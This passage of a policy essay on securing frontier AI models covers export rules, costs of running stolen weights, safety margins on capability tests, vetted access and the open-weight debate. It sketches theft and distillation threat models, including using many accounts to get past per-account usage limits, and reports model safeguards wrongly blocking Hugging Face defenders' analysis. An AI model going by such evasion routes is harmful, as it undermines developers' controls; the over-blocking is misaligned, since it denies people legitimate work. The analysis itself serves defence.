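- closed models that someone had made from published ones, if the extra training took no more than 10²⁵ operations or 10% of the total, whichever was higher;
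- closed models that had taken less computation than the most powerful published model.

The department would refuse licences for most destinations by default. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI* explains that companies headquartered in the United States and certain allied countries could use an exception, but not for exports to countries under an American arms embargo.

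The rule's restrictions thus depended on the recipient's location and ownership, not its skill, and on the computation used to train the model. Training computation is a poor guide to how well a model performs after good post-training. Most of the post-training methods that Davidson and colleagues surveyed were worth at least a fivefold increase in training computation, at a small fraction of the cost. With such a method, a model trained with 5 × 10²⁵ operations could do as well on some tasks as one trained with 2.5 × 10²⁶, and still fall outside the rule.

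The rule never had much effect. In May 2025, two days before companies had to comply, the Commerce Department announced it would not enforce the rule. A year later, GAO's *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026), a decision by Congress's audit office, found that the rule was still legally in force. The department rescinded it in a new rule, which took effect on 19 November 2026 according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

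The new rule controls computing power instead of weights. According to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), the main provision requires exporters to get a licence before supplying advanced chips to a foreign data centre that rents more than 12 million units of "total processing performance" to companies from China, Macau and other embargoed countries. An Nvidia H200 chip counts for about 15,800 units, so the threshold is roughly 760 of these chips. WilmerHale questions whether the department has the legal authority for all of this.

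Prime Intellect trained INTELLECT-3 on 512 H200 chips, or about 8 million units. A Chinese company could rent that many chips without reaching the threshold, though an older rule may apply if the company is the data centre's main user. The new rule therefore hinders training a large new model more than post-training an existing one.

### Whether running costs protect stolen weights

Controls on computing power matter more if a stolen model is expensive to run. The philosopher Toby Ord has argued that heavy use of inference compute lowers the value of stolen weights. If a model needs long reasoning or many attempts to perform at its best, a thief needs computing power as well as the weights. A thief with a computing budget of B can complete only B/c tasks if each task costs c.

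Recent prices weaken this argument for attackers who need few successes. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) in July 2026, reports that a 100-million-token run of a simulated attack on a computer network cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6. In 2024, RAND put the cost of running a leading model at under half a cent per thousand tokens, or under $500 for 100 million. At $85 a run, $1 million pays for about 11,800 runs.

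States can spend far more. RAND cites an estimate that North Korea spends $400 million to $800 million on cyber operations, and notes that the US Defense Department budgeted at least $3.7 billion for them in 2020. One per cent of $400 million would pay for 47,000 runs.

The falling price of AI capabilities helps someone who steals model weights less than it seems to. On tasks that both models always solved, AISI paid $12.50 per task for Opus 4.5 and $0.28 for DeepSeek V4-Pro, an open-weight model that came out five months later. That saving comes from switching models. Someone running stolen Opus weights would benefit only from cheaper chips and better serving software, and might decide the open-weight model was good enough.

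Ord's argument is stronger for thieves who need to run a model at scale. Banerjee, in *Why Steal Model Weights?*, doubts that a state such as Russia could make money by selling access to a stolen model, because it lacks the chips to compete with OpenAI on price. He thinks the most valuable target may be an unreleased model that greatly speeds up AI research. A thief would need enough chips to run many copies of that model, and the experiments those copies proposed, to get that benefit. A shortage of computing power would therefore limit such a thief much more than one who wanted to break into a few important networks.

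### Protecting training methods as well as weights

If part of a developer's advantage comes from its recipes, data and training environments, protecting only the weights leaves that part exposed. This is a good reason to guard code and data as carefully as weights, particularly for unreleased models.

Methods are harder to guard than weights. RAND makes this point about a model's architecture, which is compact enough for an engineer to memorize and which many more employees need to know. Much the same is true of a training recipe. The weights of a large model, by contrast, take up terabytes, so a company can at least watch for unusually large transfers. Banerjee adds that anyone able to steal the weights has probably taken many of the company's methods too.

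Secrecy also delays outsiders only until they find a recipe of their own. And it weakens safety testing, since testers outside the company can't match a capable attacker if they don't know the best methods. Casper and colleagues want developers to be more open about methods and evaluations, because they consider this essential to a science of managing open-weight risks. A sensible compromise would be to lock up the code and data, share elicitation methods with trusted testers, and accept that general know-how will spread as people change jobs.

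### Adding a safety margin to test scores

A developer could add a margin to the score from its own tests to allow for what outsiders will find later. It could set the margin by measuring how fast the score rises with effort. In an earlier example, a test team put in 25 person-years and a research community put in 380, which is nearly four doublings. If each doubling adds 4 points, the margin would be about 16 points. A model that scored 45 in the developer's tests would then count as about 61 and exceed a limit of 60.

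A single safety margin is hard to set because the choice of agent program changes scores by very different amounts. Google's agent program added 69 points to GPT-4 Turbo's score on buffer overflows, while Liu and Han found almost no average difference between Claude Code and mini-SWE-agent on software repairs. A 69-point margin would rule out nearly every useful model, but having no margin would have left the Google gain, the largest recorded here, unaccounted for. Averaging the published gains would give too high a figure, because they come mostly from successful attempts to raise scores.

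A developer can still estimate a margin separately for each kind of task. It could pay a second team to try to beat the first team's score, and use the improvement as the minimum margin. A large improvement would mean the first score was unreliable and the developer should continue testing. The *Overview of the Code of Practice* on artificialintelligenceact.eu notes that the European code already expects safety margins in the risk levels that companies define. Companies could base those margins on the measured improvement.

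### Retesting released models

Elicitation methods improve after a model is released, so a developer or public agency could retest old models with newer methods. Cursor's two models, both built from the same Kimi K2.5 weights, show how much results can change within about two months.

For open-weight models, though, the result may come too late to prevent harm, since nobody can recall the copies. Attackers might even learn from a published warning which model to download. The test is still useful because software companies can fix the kinds of flaw that the old model now finds, and developers can consider the result before publishing a stronger model. Under the European code, if an older model stops counting as safe, a company that used it as the comparison for a newer model has six months to find another comparison or carry out a full assessment.

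Retesting is more useful before the weights are public. Casper and colleagues discuss staged release, in which a developer offers partial access first and publishes the weights later. In the invented case, outsiders would close half the gap in the first four months and three-quarters in eight, so the developer would see much of the improvement while it could still withhold the weights. In practice it would see less, because customers of a service can't train the model freely, so the developer would need to give some outside teams deeper access during this stage.

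### Fuller access for vetted users

Filters meant to stop attackers can also block defenders. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts open-weight models, Hugging Face's staff tried to analyse the attack with advanced closed models. The models' safeguards misclassified this work as an attack and blocked it, so the staff used open-weight models instead, according to CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight*. An AI company could avoid such failures by checking users' identity and purpose, then giving suitable users a less restricted version of its model.

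Vetting reduces the risk from each user but can't remove it, and the remaining risk adds up. If each of n holders has a chance p of leaking the weights in a year, independently of the others, the chance of at least one leak is

$$1 - (1-p)^n$$

With a 1% chance for each of 100 holders, this is 63%. Both the LLaMA and the Mistral leak happened this way.

But vetted users don't always need the weights file. Under the European code, test teams should get the model's internal activity, its word probabilities and a version with the fewest safeguards, as far as the test requires and with security measures to match. A company can provide all of these on its own computers. If it later finds that a user has lied or lost control of an account, it can end their access, although the user keeps whatever the model has already written. Vetting also tends to favour established institutions, which can easily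 prove who they are, over independent researchers who may be just as skilled.

### The dispute over open release

In July 2026 more than 70 companies, including Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, signed a letter urging policymakers not to ban open-weight models. The signatories conceded that such models carry "real and distinct risks", according to CBS News. But they argued that open weights make advanced AI more accessible, increase transparency and help people find and fix flaws, and that defenders need models comparable to those attackers use.

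Anthropic did not sign. Days later its chief executive, Dario Amodei, rejected the idea that publishing weights helps people build safeguards. According to CBS News, he thought publication was at least as likely to make building them harder.

There is evidence for both positions. In the Hugging Face investigation, defenders clearly needed a model without a company's filters. Casper and colleagues report that DeepSeek-R1 let independent researchers study the safety of a model close to the leading ones. But they also report that people have made thousands of versions of open text models without safeguards, and that modified open image models have become the most common tools for producing synthetic images of child sexual abuse. Anthropic, by contrast, could ban users who had used Claude in ways that might support biological weapons development, because it could see what they were doing. Both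 sides also have commercial interests, since Nvidia sells chips to anyone who runs a model and Anthropic sells access to closed models.

The elicitation gap affects this dispute because publication gives attackers and defenders the same file but not the same ability to use it. If getting good results takes skilled staff and a lot of computation, large companies and governments will get the most out of an open model, and many of them are defenders. If agent programs remove the need for skill, amateurs gain the most. RAND's second trial, in which Claude Code solved every challenge with simple prompts, suggests that computer security is moving that way. Defenders can use the same agents to find flaws, but they still have to repair and update every affected system, while an attacker needs only one system they missed. In biology, where practical skill still limits novices, publication may add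 less danger for now.

A single rule for all open-weight models is hard to justify because a model's danger depends on which abilities it has, who could extract them and whether defenders would have time to respond. A developer could publish the weights of a model that poses little danger even after determined fine-tuning, and offer one with strong attacking abilities only through a hosted service until defenders have used it.

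### Two ways around a control on weights

Even perfect protection of closed weights would delay most attackers only until an open-weight model reached the same level. AISI compared two open models with earlier closed ones on 70 short security tasks. GLM-5.2, which Z.ai released in June 2026, did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 from February. DeepSeek V4-Pro matched Opus 4.5, which was five months older. On long simulated attacks, GLM-5.2 was nearly seven months behind, and DeepSeek V4-Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, a weaker closed model released seven months before it. AISI had measured a lag of 6 to 10 months for open models released between January and September 2025.

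AISI made no special effort to get the best out of the open models, so the true lag may be slightly shorter. But the comparison covers only computer security, and AISI warns that the results don't predict when open models will match the large advances that the closed models Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in April 2026.

The lag also limits what a thief gains. If an equally good open model will appear in four to seven months, and the thief needs three months to get the stolen one working well, the advantage lasts one to four months. It lasts longer if the thief takes an unreleased model. The 2025 export rule partly reflected this logic by exempting closed models trained with less computation than the most powerful open one. A few months can still be valuable. AISI sees the lag as time for defenders with the strongest closed models to find and repair weaknesses before everyone has similar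 tools.

A competitor can also copy a model's abilities by distillation, which requires only the model's answers, not its weights. *US Agencies Warn China Is Systematically Extracting Frontier AI Capabilities* (Townsend, 2026) reports that the NSA, CISA and the FBI have warned that Chinese AI companies use this method against leading American models. RAND lists distillation among the ways to steal a model.

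Distillation doesn't reproduce the original model. Early imitations of ChatGPT, for example, copied its style much better than its knowledge. But distillation can still transfer a great deal with enough good examples, as INTELLECT-3's use of reasoning from DeepSeek-R1 suggests. Prime Intellect fine-tuned INTELLECT-3 on about 220 billion tokens. Based on RAND's 2024 estimate, generating that much text would cost at most about $1.1 million, close to what an outside attacker is expected to spend on a theft under the European code.

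A company can make distillation harder by limiting each customer's usage, hiding the model's reasoning and checking customers' identities. But if each account were limited to 10 million tokens a day, someone with 1,000 accounts could still collect 220 billion tokens in 22 days. To stop this, the company would have to recognise that the same person controlled the accounts, and closing them would not recover the answers already collected.
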